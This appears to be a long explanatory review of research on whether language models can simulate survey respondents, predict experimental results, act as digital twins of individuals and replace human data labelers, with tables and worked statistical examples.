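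Grief-Albert and colleagues face a similar difficulty because they compared answers from 2019 with those of models whose training text ran to 2024 or 2025. A model might reproduce the opinions of one period or blend several. A better test would be to train a model on surveys up to a certain date, then ask it about a subject on which opinion later changed. To be useful, the model would have to be more accurate than a forecast that repeats the last survey.

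## Can models predict the results of experiments on people?

Language models can often predict which of several treatments will affect people most, at least in survey experiments that present everything as text. They predict the size of the effects much less reliably, and simulated participants often show effects that real ones don't.

### The first simulated experiments

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) proposed testing models with "Turing experiments." The researcher writes the transcript of an experiment up to a participant's decision, has the model continue it, and repeats this for many simulated participants. The aim is to reproduce the behavior of a whole sample, rather than imitate one person as in the original Turing test.

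Aher and colleagues tried four experiments. The first was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The second used sentences that readers tend to misread at first, such as "The old man the boat." The third was based on Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person electric shocks. The fourth collected many people's guesses at general-knowledge questions. The researchers wrote some new materials, including their own obedience scenario, so that the models couldn't simply recall the originals.

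Larger models often behaved more like people, but not in the guessing experiment. People's guesses about an obscure quantity vary widely, while some of the larger models gave the correct answer for one simulated participant after another. Aher and colleagues called this hyper-accuracy distortion, and it would ruin any experiment that depends on what people don't know.

The economist John Horton (2023) suggested using a language model as *homo silicus*, a counterpart to *homo economicus*, the rational person of economic theory. A researcher gives the model money, information and preferences, puts it in a situation and observes its choice. Horton saw this mainly as a cheap way to pilot studies before running them on people.

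### Seventy survey experiments

The best evidence for this use is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered all the experiments, recording their plans in advance.

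GPT-4 received a description of a hypothetical American, the text shown in one condition, and the survey question, and estimated how that person would respond. Averaging over a representative set of such people gives a simulated mean for each condition, and the predicted effect is the difference:

predicted effect = simulated mean with the treatment − simulated mean without it

If simulated people's average support for a carbon tax is 62 out of 100 when they read a message and 58 when they don't, the message's predicted effect is 4 points.

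The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. According to the economist Steve Bickley, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

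Recall of published results probably doesn't explain this success, because the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff. In a 2024 working paper on an earlier version of the archive, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies.

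The correlations were lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that each test many treatments at once, but they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason is that a megastudy's treatments are often all serious attempts to achieve the same thing, so their effects differ less and are harder to rank.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks, then tested several of these on their archives of experiments. The uses were piloting a study, choosing among interventions, and identifying published effects that need replication. One of the risks was bias. GPT-4 predicted results generally well across demographic groups, though somewhat better for white and Republican participants. Pew found that digital twins estimated opinions less accurately for Republicans, but estimating a group's opinions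 is a different task from predicting how its answers will change in an experiment.

Another risk was misuse. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Bickley points out that a model might refuse to write such posts but still pick the most effective ones from a list.

### Why the order can be right and the sizes wrong

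GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation can't detect this, because doubling every prediction doesn't change the correlation. The table shows made-up effects of four messages, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Message | Real effect | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
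| 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Correlation with real effects | | 1.00 | 0.60 | undefined |
| Average error | | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Forecast A is better for picking the strongest message, but for judging whether a campaign is worth its cost, it is no more accurate than assuming that none of the messages works.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, use a measure that also penalizes the wrong scale. The concordance correlation is

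*ρ* × 2*σₐσₕ* / (*σₐ*² + *σₕ*² + (*μₐ* − *μₕ*)²)

where *ρ* is the ordinary correlation, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the simulated (*a*) and human (*h*) effects. Forecast A scores 0.40 and forecast B scores 0.60.

GPT-4's raw predictions were close to forecast A. Shao and colleagues found that the predictions' squared error on the 156 comparisons was only 10% lower than if GPT-4 had predicted no effect every time. Multiplying all the predictions by a single factor, estimated from the other experiments, made the error 66% lower instead. This correction is simple, but it requires human results from similar experiments, and a different model or type of experiment may need a different factor.

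Without the correction, a researcher planning a study would recruit too few people, as with the simulated feeling thermometers. A researcher who expects twice the real effect would recruit only a quarter of the people needed, so a study meant to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect would have about a 29% chance.

Because many real effects are small, a simulation can also appear to match them without predicting anything. Shao and colleagues counted a prediction as a match if the 90% interval for its error lay within 0.20 standard deviations of zero. GPT-4's raw predictions matched 58 of the 156 effects, while a forecast of no effect matched 72. For such a forecast, the condition is

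|*b*| + 1.645 × *SE* < 0.20

where *b* is the human effect and *SE* its standard error. Researchers can therefore check in advance whether a match would mean anything. GPT-4 did match 16 effects that the forecast of no effect missed, compared with fewer than two expected from noise. It had learned something about the effects, but 42 of its 58 matches would have been there anyway.

### Effects that people don't show

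Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to repeat 156 published psychology and management experiments in which participants respond to an imagined scenario. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. The simulated effects were two to three times as large as those in the human studies.

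When the original study had found no significant effect, the models still produced one in 68% to 83% of cases. Significant simulated effects were about as common when people hadn't shown the effect as when they had, so significance alone is very weak evidence that an effect is real. The direction of the simulated effect may be more informative. Some of the human studies may also have been too small to detect a real effect, so some of the extra effects in the simulations may be real.

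In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Li says the effects are inflated because every simulated participant comes from the same model, which makes differences between conditions larger and differences within them smaller. Smaller differences within conditions can make an effect statistically significant on their own. Suppose two groups of 100 people differ by 0.1 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. The test statistic is 0.1 / (1 × √(2/100)) ≈ 0.7, well below the roughly 2 needed for significance. If a simulation reproduces both groups' averages exactly but has a standard deviation of 0.3, the statistic is about 2.4, and the difference wrongly appears significant.

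The models reproduced far fewer findings on race, gender and ethics. According to Li's team, they tended to give ethically safe answers even when the prompt told them to ignore social norms. The method in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy overall, but it also had trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a replication of 45 media studies in which more than 19,000 personas based on Claude 3.5 reproduced 76% of main effects and 68% of all effects.

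These replication rates are hard to interpret because the models' training data may include descriptions of the published experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested classic psychological effects and found that some appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. A one-sentence persona could also erase, weaken or reverse an effect.

### When changing a price changes other things

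Researchers normally keep participants unaware of the experimental design, and most simulations copy this by showing the model one condition at a time. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) argue that this can stop a simulated experiment from being a controlled one. In a real experiment, a shopper sees a randomly assigned price while everything else stays the same. In a simulation, the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out about the shopper and the store, and the price in the prompt affects what it fills in.

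Suppose the chance that a shopper buys a drink is 0.50 − 0.20(*p* − *c*), where *p* is its price in dollars and *c* is a rival's price. Both start at $4. If an experiment raises *p* to $5 and keeps *c* at $4, purchases fall from 50% to 30%. But a model simulating the shopper might respond to the $5 price as if the whole store were expensive and the rival cost $4.90. Simulated purchases would then fall only to 48%, and the researcher would conclude that shoppers hardly care about price.

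Gui and Toubia simulated purchases of 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They first had GPT-4o mini fill in missing details. When the product's price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the competing product and the last purchase, and a later expiration date. They then compared the simulated purchases with the answers of 991 Americans. People bought less as prices rose, but the simulated shoppers bought most at middling prices, perhaps partly because a very cheap product seemed close to its expiration date.

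The experiment measures P(purchase | do(price)), the chance of buying when the experimenter sets the price. Most of the training text reflects P(purchase | price), the chance of buying at a price that arose in the ordinary way. The same prompt can express either question, and no model can give one answer that is right for both.

Adding some of the missing details, such as demographics, did help. But when Gui and Toubia fixed the competitor's price in a test with Coca-Cola, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice the competitor's price. In another test, which added psychological traits and other facts a few at a time, the error fell at first and then rose.

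Gui and Toubia prefer to reveal the design, telling the model that the price is random and what range it comes from. This reduced the error of every GPT model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. It also made training on human answers more effective. The table gives GPT-4o mini's average error in the probability of buying.

| Model | Design hidden | Design revealed |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.532 | 0.397 |
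| Trained on survey answers for other products | 0.134 | 0.113 |
| Same, with irrelevant Amazon purchases added | 0.233 | 0.120 |

In the lower two rows, each column uses the same kind of prompt for training and testing. Without training, the model still missed by 40 points after it was told about the design. The original simulation was less accurate than guessing 50% for every product, which could never miss by more than 50 points.

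The comparison also changed two things at once. The first prompt cast the model as a customer, and the second cast it as an expert predicting the choices of customers who don't know the design. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking for a forecast instead of a simulated choice. A persuasive message usually gives fewer clues about a person's surroundings than a price does, so the problem is probably less severe for many of the survey experiments in the *Nature* study.

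### Strategic games

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Gao, Burtch and colleagues tested eight models on the 11–20 money request game, in which a good choice depends on what the other player will do. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20. Asking for 19 therefore earns 39 if the other player asks for 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People typically ask for 17.

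Over 1,000 sessions each, most of the models asked for 20 or 19. Too much rationality doesn't explain this, because players in equilibrium would make those two requests only 15% of the time. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching, so the choices that players mix between must pay equally well on average. Asking for 20 always earns 20, and asking for 19 earns an average of 19 + 20 × P(20). These are equal when players ask for 20 5% of the time. The same reasoning gives 10% for 19.

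Some models misunderstood the rules. The two Claude 3 models sometimes assumed that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more. Changing the language of the prompt, or telling the model to play as a human or a rational player, also changed the results. Personas based on 143 Americans didn't make the answers more human, and Centaur didn't match people either, despite its training on human choices. Only a version of GPT-4o trained on the original participants' answers to this game matched them, and it may have just copied those answers.

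Gao and colleagues suspect that earlier successes with games came partly from memory. The models could recite the rules of the beauty contest, a famous game that tests the same kind of reasoning, in 75% to 100% of attempts, but almost never those of the 11–20 game. Memory can't fully explain how well models do, though. When Liu, Shang and colleagues had ten newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, take part in 12 classic studies, the models did worst on the strategic games, even though these were among the best known.

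The main score estimates the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. It averaged 0.34 for strategic games and 0.46 for social psychology, and the best combination of model and prompt reached 0.53 overall. The simulations matched human effect sizes less well. The highest concordance was 0.27, compared with about 0.93 for an ideal human replication, and no simulation's effects correlated with the human effects above 0.31.

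That is far below GPT-4's 0.81 on survey experiments. The classic studies use very different tasks and measures, which probably makes their effects harder to rank, and 12 studies is a small sample. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive. Larger models had done better in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), where the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 reproduced three of nine operations-management experiments and the 72-billion-parameter version reproduced seven. Liu, Shang and colleagues found no such pattern. Adding demographics improved the main score for nine of their ten models, while longer backstories helped some and hurt others.

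### Newer models and direct forecasts

A newer model can also err by underestimating effects. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate the participants of two experiments in which people learned how many others support action on climate change. The simulated effect on intentions matched the human effect in three of four tests, but a forecast of no effect would have matched in all four. The information changed people's beliefs about what others think by 0.35 standard deviations, but changed the simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.07. Halving Sonnet's effects, as GPT-4's would have required, would have made this error worse.

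Researchers who need only the size of an effect can ask a model for it directly, without simulating participants. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, did this for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

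*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports a broader test, run in November 2026. The models read the plans of economics studies, nearly all randomized trials, and forecast results that came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model tested, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
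|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.05 standard deviations. Its forecasts were also close to the right scale, since a forecast one unit higher went with a reported effect about 0.86 units higher. Part of its error comes from sampling error in the studies' own estimates.

The test covers only results that Vivalt could match to a detailed plan, and studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast. It also didn't compare these forecasts with simulated participants in the same studies, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over GPT-4 comes from the newer models and how much from asking for a forecast directly. A direct forecast also gives researchers no individual responses to examine.

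The models' uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate. For every model except GPT-5.1, the 80% intervals contained the reported effect about 75% to 83% of the time, and wider intervals generally went with larger errors. Vivalt suggests running experiments on people where the forecast is most uncertain and the result could change a decision.

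## Can a model stand in for one particular person?

A model given a long interview with someone, or hundreds of that person's earlier answers, can predict many of their other survey answers. It does much worse when the new questions are unlike that material. Most of the evidence comes from two large studies, one led from Stanford and one from Columbia, whose results at first seem to contradict each other.

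### How to build a digital twin

Most digital twins are ordinary language models with a very long prompt. The prompt contains a transcript of an interview with the person, their past survey answers, or both, followed by new questions and an instruction to answer as that person would. Researchers can also train a model on people's answers instead.

The 1,052 Americans whose twins were mentioned earlier took part in the Stanford study *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). Each participant consented to being simulated and spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer. The interviewer followed a sociologists' script about people's life stories and views on society, and added about 80 follow-up questions of its own. The participants also answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for money, and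 took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

In November 2026 Park and colleagues revised the study, using Claude Opus 5.5 to play the twins. The table shows how often a twin gave the same answer as the real person on 150 survey questions. When a prompt included a person's survey answers, the researchers left out the ones they wanted to predict.

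| Information about the person | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 35.2% |
| Age, gender, race, party and ideology | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and other survey answers, with a trained model | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview and survey answers together closed about 65% of the gap between the demographic twins' accuracy and how consistently people repeated their own answers. A program's accuracy can exceed that consistency if it always predicts a person's usual answer.

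The trained model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, did best partly because it had learned from about 840 other participants' answers to the same questions. It could therefore fill in answers missing from a survey, but we can't infer from the 75.2% how it would do on a question nobody has answered yet. The same model trained with only demographic information got 62.2%, so most of its advantage over demographic twins came from the personal material.

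The interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For instance, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. Much shorter interviews might be nearly as useful, since randomly removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries gave an accuracy of 68.7%, which suggests that the model relies more on the facts in an interview than on how the person speaks.

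Several of the researchers have a commercial interest in this work. Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein cofounded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behavior, and Robb Willer owns a stake in it. Another author cofounded Prior Foundry, which simulates populations. The researchers designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, but made the revisions afterward.

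### Eight distortions

Park and colleagues also measured eight ways in which the twins, as a group, differ from the people. The last column shows how much of the gap between the demographic twins and the human value closed when the prompt included the interview and survey answers.

| Distortion | Demographic twins | Interview and survey twins | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong averages (error in standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
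| Too little variety (spread relative to people's) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Wrong distribution (earth mover's distance in answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers too closely linked (average correlation between questions) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Too few dimensions of opinion (share of variation on the main one) | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Attitudes too closely tied to ideology (average correlation) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
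| Inflated experimental effects (ratio to the human effect) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality (excess in the direction of the highest earnings) | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The personal material roughly halved seven of the distortions, but the remaining distortions are still large enough to mislead researchers. Using even the best-informed of these twins, a political scientist studying polarization would conclude that Americans' attitudes are much more closely tied to ideology than they are, and someone planning an experiment would expect effects about five times too large.

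The trained model closed a median of 69% of the gaps, compared with 53.5% for the prompted twins. The experimental effects it predicted were about the right size on average, but it had trained on other participants' responses to the same experiments. In one of the five experiments, it predicted no effect where people showed a clear one.

### Games played for money

The twins failed most clearly in the economic games. In one of them, the public goods game, each of four players receives $4 and decides how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. No prompted twin predicted people's choices meaningfully better than guessing the average choice for everyone. Within each game, the twins' choices correlated with the real ones at only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.44 for people's own choices two weeks apart.

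Park and colleagues blame hyper-rationality, a tendency to be more rational than people are, but their results only partly support this. In the public goods game, a player earns the most by contributing nothing, and the twins with both kinds of material contributed less than people did (56% of their money compared with 74%). In the trust game, a player sends money to a partner, who receives three times as much and may return some of it. Partners returned enough that sending everything earned the most on average. But the twins sent only 52%, while people sent 68%, so the twins were further from the most profitable choice, and the measure ignores errors in that direction.

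When the prompt contained nothing about the person, the model sent half in the trust game and contributed half in the public goods game. The twins seem to have stayed close to this default, whether or not it was rational. Personal information did bring the twins closer to people in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate. Demographic twins cooperated 98% of the time, the better-informed twins 70%, and people 64%.

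### Where the figure of 85% came from

The first version of the Stanford study, from 2024, became known for a different number, 85%. Twins based on the interviews and played by GPT-4o matched 68.85% of people's survey answers, and people matched 81.25% of their own when asked again. Park and colleagues divided each twin's accuracy by that person's own consistency and averaged the results, which gave 0.85. The Decoder's headline, *1,000 AI agents can now predict human behavior with 85% accuracy*, makes this ratio sound like the share of answers the twins got right.

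By the same calculation, twins with only demographic information scored 71%. The interviews improved the score by 14 percentage points, which is a real gain but much smaller than one would assume from the 85% figure alone.

The 2026 revision also dropped 27 survey questions that the interviews had asked in nearly identical form. On the remaining 150, the GPT-4o interview twins matched 65.6% of answers. A more serious correction involved the five experiments. The 2024 version reported a correlation of 0.98 between their simulated and human effect sizes, but an analysis error had inflated one study's effects. The corrected correlation for GPT-4o is 0.68, which is very uncertain because it is based on only five experiments.

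### The Columbia study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in September 2026) gave digital twins a harder test. It used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues created for building twins of more than 2,000 Americans (*Database Report*, 2025). The dataset contains each person's answers to over 500 questions on demographics, personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other subjects. Several researchers worked on both projects, so they were testing twins they had helped to create.

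For the new test, Peng and colleagues invited people from the dataset to join 19 preregistered studies and had GPT-4.1 answer as each participant's twin. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Many of the studies used new materials, which couldn't have been in the model's training data.

Accuracy is 1 minus the fraction of the scale's length that separates the twin's answer from the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. Another measure, calculated for each outcome, is the correlation between twins' and people's answers across participants.

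| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of extra answers made almost no difference to accuracy, though an earlier test on the same panel suggests there was some room for improvement. In that test the twins' accuracy was 0.72, which was 88% of people's own test-retest consistency, implying that people's consistency was about 0.82.

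Like Pew's twins, these weren't very good at estimating averages. They missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only ten people.

Changing the model didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the dataset, and Centaur. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero.

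### Five distortions, and how much they matter

Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five kinds:

- **Insufficient individuation.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave with no information about the person than to the person's own answers.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closer still to those of twins built from demographics alone.
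- **Representation bias.** Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.
- **Ideological biases.** The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of technology, including hiring algorithms.
- **Hyper-rationality.** The twins tended to know the right answer to factual questions and made fewer of the usual errors of judgment. They did show a strong preference for default options in a famous experiment on the subject, but not in a new one, so they may have been repeating a published result.

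The evidence for the first two is weaker than it looks, because even an ideal predictor would probably fail the same tests. Peng and colleagues also trained a standard statistical model on the 500 answers, and its predictions correlated with people's real answers at less than 0.29. If 0.29 is the highest correlation possible, ideal predictions would typically differ from the overall average by 0.29 standard deviations, but from people's real answers by √(1 − 0.29²) ≈ 0.96. They would be much closer to a generic answer than to people's real answers.

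In their revision, Park and colleagues made a more informative check. They compared each twin's answers with the generic answers of a model given no information about the person, and looked at which was right when the two differed. In those cases, the twins with both kinds of material matched the person 67% of the time, and the generic answer matched at most 25% of the time. Overall, these twins agreed with the person on 73% of questions and with the generic answer on 64%. Demographic twins agreed with the person less often (61%) than with the generic answer (75%).

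Some of the representation bias may come from differences in how consistently people answer. In the Stanford data, participants with the least education and the lowest incomes were the hardest to predict, but they also changed their own answers most over two weeks. The difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 points for demographic twins and 2.7 points for the better-informed twins. The corresponding difference in people's own consistency was 3.5 points.

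The two studies disagree about political moderates, who were among the hardest people to predict in the Stanford interviews. Differences in scoring may explain the disagreement. Moderates may choose the middle of a scale more often, and a middle answer can never be very far from the twin's answer. That would not have raised the measured accuracy for moderates in the Stanford study, because Park and colleagues gave no credit for near misses.

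### Why the two studies sound opposed

How useful the twins in the Columbia study appear can depend on the measure. For one outcome, participants rated how much they felt a lack of control. Using the full set of answers instead of demographics alone raised the correlation between twins and people from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Suppose one person's true rating of how in control they feel is 2 out of 7 and another's is 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and would be one point off each time. Better-informed twins might answer 3 and 5, which is no more accurate but correctly shows who feels less in control. That ranking would help a company choose whom to contact first, though it wouldn't improve the company's estimate of any one person's rating.

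The studies also calculate correlation differently. Park and colleagues' main personality result compares each person's five trait scores with the twin's five scores. This correlation was 0.86 for the twins with both kinds of material, but demographic twins reached 0.73 because many people have similar profiles. Peng and colleagues compare different people on the same trait, which is a harder test. By that measure, the Stanford interview twins had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.86 when people retook the test themselves.

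But 0.56 is far above 0.20, and the Stanford twins gained about 12 percentage points over demographics on the survey questions, while the Columbia twins gained almost nothing. The difference in models can't explain much of this, since even GPT-4o gained 9 points from the interviews. The type of question probably matters most. The Stanford survey asked about people's lives and general attitudes, which the interviews and other survey answers also covered. Many of the Columbia studies put people in unfamiliar situations. In the economic games, which were similarly unfamiliar, the Stanford twins' correlation fell to 0.11, lower than the Columbia average.

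The Stanford results therefore support using twins to predict further answers on subjects the person has already discussed. The Columbia results are a better guide to what happens when a researcher asks an existing set of twins about something new, as companies would often like to do.

### Personality tests and errors of judgment

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, also found that the choice of material matters. On a personality questionnaire, twins given only a selection of the person's answers closely related to personality did nearly as well as twins given everything known about the person. This result is useful to companies that already hold customer data. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) builds twins from existing data, in this case a panel survey on subjects such as employment, family and household equipment. We expect such twins to do best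 on questions closely related to those subjects.

Zhang and Ma then tested six models on 16 well-known effects in judgment and decision-making, using people from Twin-2K-500 for comparison. Each model reproduced between 5 and 11 of the effects. In one test, an irrelevant number is supposed to influence people's guesses about how many countries are in Africa, but the digital twins often gave the correct answer, 54. In another, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, but fewer than 10% of the digital twins refused it in each of the five models with reported figures.

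Even when a twin gets a plausible personality score, the score may not mean the same thing as a person's. A questionnaire measures a trait by combining several answers, some of which reflect the trait more strongly than others. Psychologists compare scores between groups only if each answer reflects the trait about as strongly in one group as in the other. Zhang and Ma found that this strength differed between people and twins in every comparison, usually for more than half of the questions.

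A model can also have a low average error without capturing how individuals differ. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this pattern when models predicted personality scores from people's writing. The predictions often stayed close to the population average or to the model's own defaults. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

### Twins or a small survey?

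A researcher who already has detailed data on a panel of people may not need digital twins. They could put a new question to some of the panel, train a statistical model on the answers, and use it to predict everyone else's. Peng and colleagues found that this method needed about 180 real answers to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy.

Park and colleagues similarly found that a statistical model trained on 200 people's answers to a question predicted the other people's answers about as well as the interview twins did. The model needed about 840 answers to match the twins that had both the interview and the survey data.

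Twins are therefore most useful when a researcher has too many questions to put each one to a couple of hundred people, or can't ask people at all. The researcher can build twins without having anyone's answers to the new question, but still has to collect the personal material. The Stanford participants received $60 each for the interview and first round of tests, so building twins for a single question would usually cost more than asking people directly.

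## Can models replace the people who label data?

Language models can replace a typical human labeler on many tasks but fail on others that people find easy, so researchers have to test each task separately. In a broad test from November 2026, models were good enough in a third to a half of cases. They are much less useful for showing how people react differently to the same text.

### Correct answers and personal reactions

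Some labeling questions have a right answer. A photograph either shows a truck or doesn't, and a skin specialist can tell whether a mole has an irregular border. Researchers hire people to answer these questions only to get the right answer, so a model that is right more often than those people is a better labeler, even when it disagrees with them.

Other labels record a reaction, such as how offensive someone finds a comment. These reactions aren't right or wrong, so a model can't be more accurate than the raters. It can only match them more or less closely, and the researcher has to decide whose reactions it should match.

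Many labeling tasks can be defined either by a written standard or by people's reactions. "Hate speech" might mean anything that fits a platform's written definition or anything that readers experience as hateful. An expert can check whether a post fits the definition but can't decide for readers whether they find it hateful.

### Comparisons with crowd workers and experts

An early result strongly favored the models. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, using 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media companies moderate content. The tasks were to decide whether a text was relevant, what topic it covered, what position it took on an American internet law, and whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution. The model and the workers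 followed the same written instructions as trained research assistants, whose labels served as the correct answers.

The model was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, and each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label. However, the comparison counted only texts on which two research assistants agreed, which leaves out many of the hardest cases. Even on the texts they agreed on, the model's accuracy in judging relevance ranged from 59% to 83%.

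Gilardi and colleagues also found that two runs of the model agreed with each other at least 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two research assistants and 56% for two crowd workers. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

A model can outperform crowd workers and still be worse than an expert, and newer comparisons with experts are mixed. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) scored labels of evaluative language in TED talks against those of a senior linguist. Models did better than non-expert annotators on some categories, but the non-experts did badly on several. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compared seven models, some of them very small, with expert coding of 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The models had trouble coding the 115 features, which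 included a ritual's function and duration.

### The alternative annotator test

An accuracy of 80% doesn't show whether a model can replace a person, since a human labeler might score 75% or 95% on the same texts. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed comparing the model with each human labeler in turn. At least three people label a sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels the same ones. The test then has four steps:

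1. Leave out one person. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the model and the share who agree with the person left out.
2. Calculate how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's (*ρ*<sub>model</sub>), and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's (*ρ*<sub>person</sub>). A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether *ρ*<sub>model</sub> is significantly greater than *ρ*<sub>person</sub> − *ε*, where *ε* is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
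4. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara label 100 tweets as political or not. To compare the model with Ann, the test checks how well each agrees with Ben and Cara. The model agrees better on 12 tweets, Ann agrees better on 10, and they tie on 78. The model is therefore at least as good as Ann on 90% of tweets, and she is at least as good as the model on 88%. If *ε* is 0.1, the model wins against Ann if 90% is significantly more than 78%, which is her 88% minus 10 percentage points. It is (*p* ≈ 0.006), so the model wins. If it also wins against Ben but not against Cara, it has won against two of the three people and passes.

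Calderon and colleagues suggest an *ε* of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. A model can therefore pass while falling further short of an expert than of a crowd worker, a trade-off that may not be worthwhile in medicine. They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. Results also varied within the dataset of skin lesion images, where the models passed on questions about color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

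The original test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens with crowd work. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their version repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether disagreement rises by no more than 10%. They tried it on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video with 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6.

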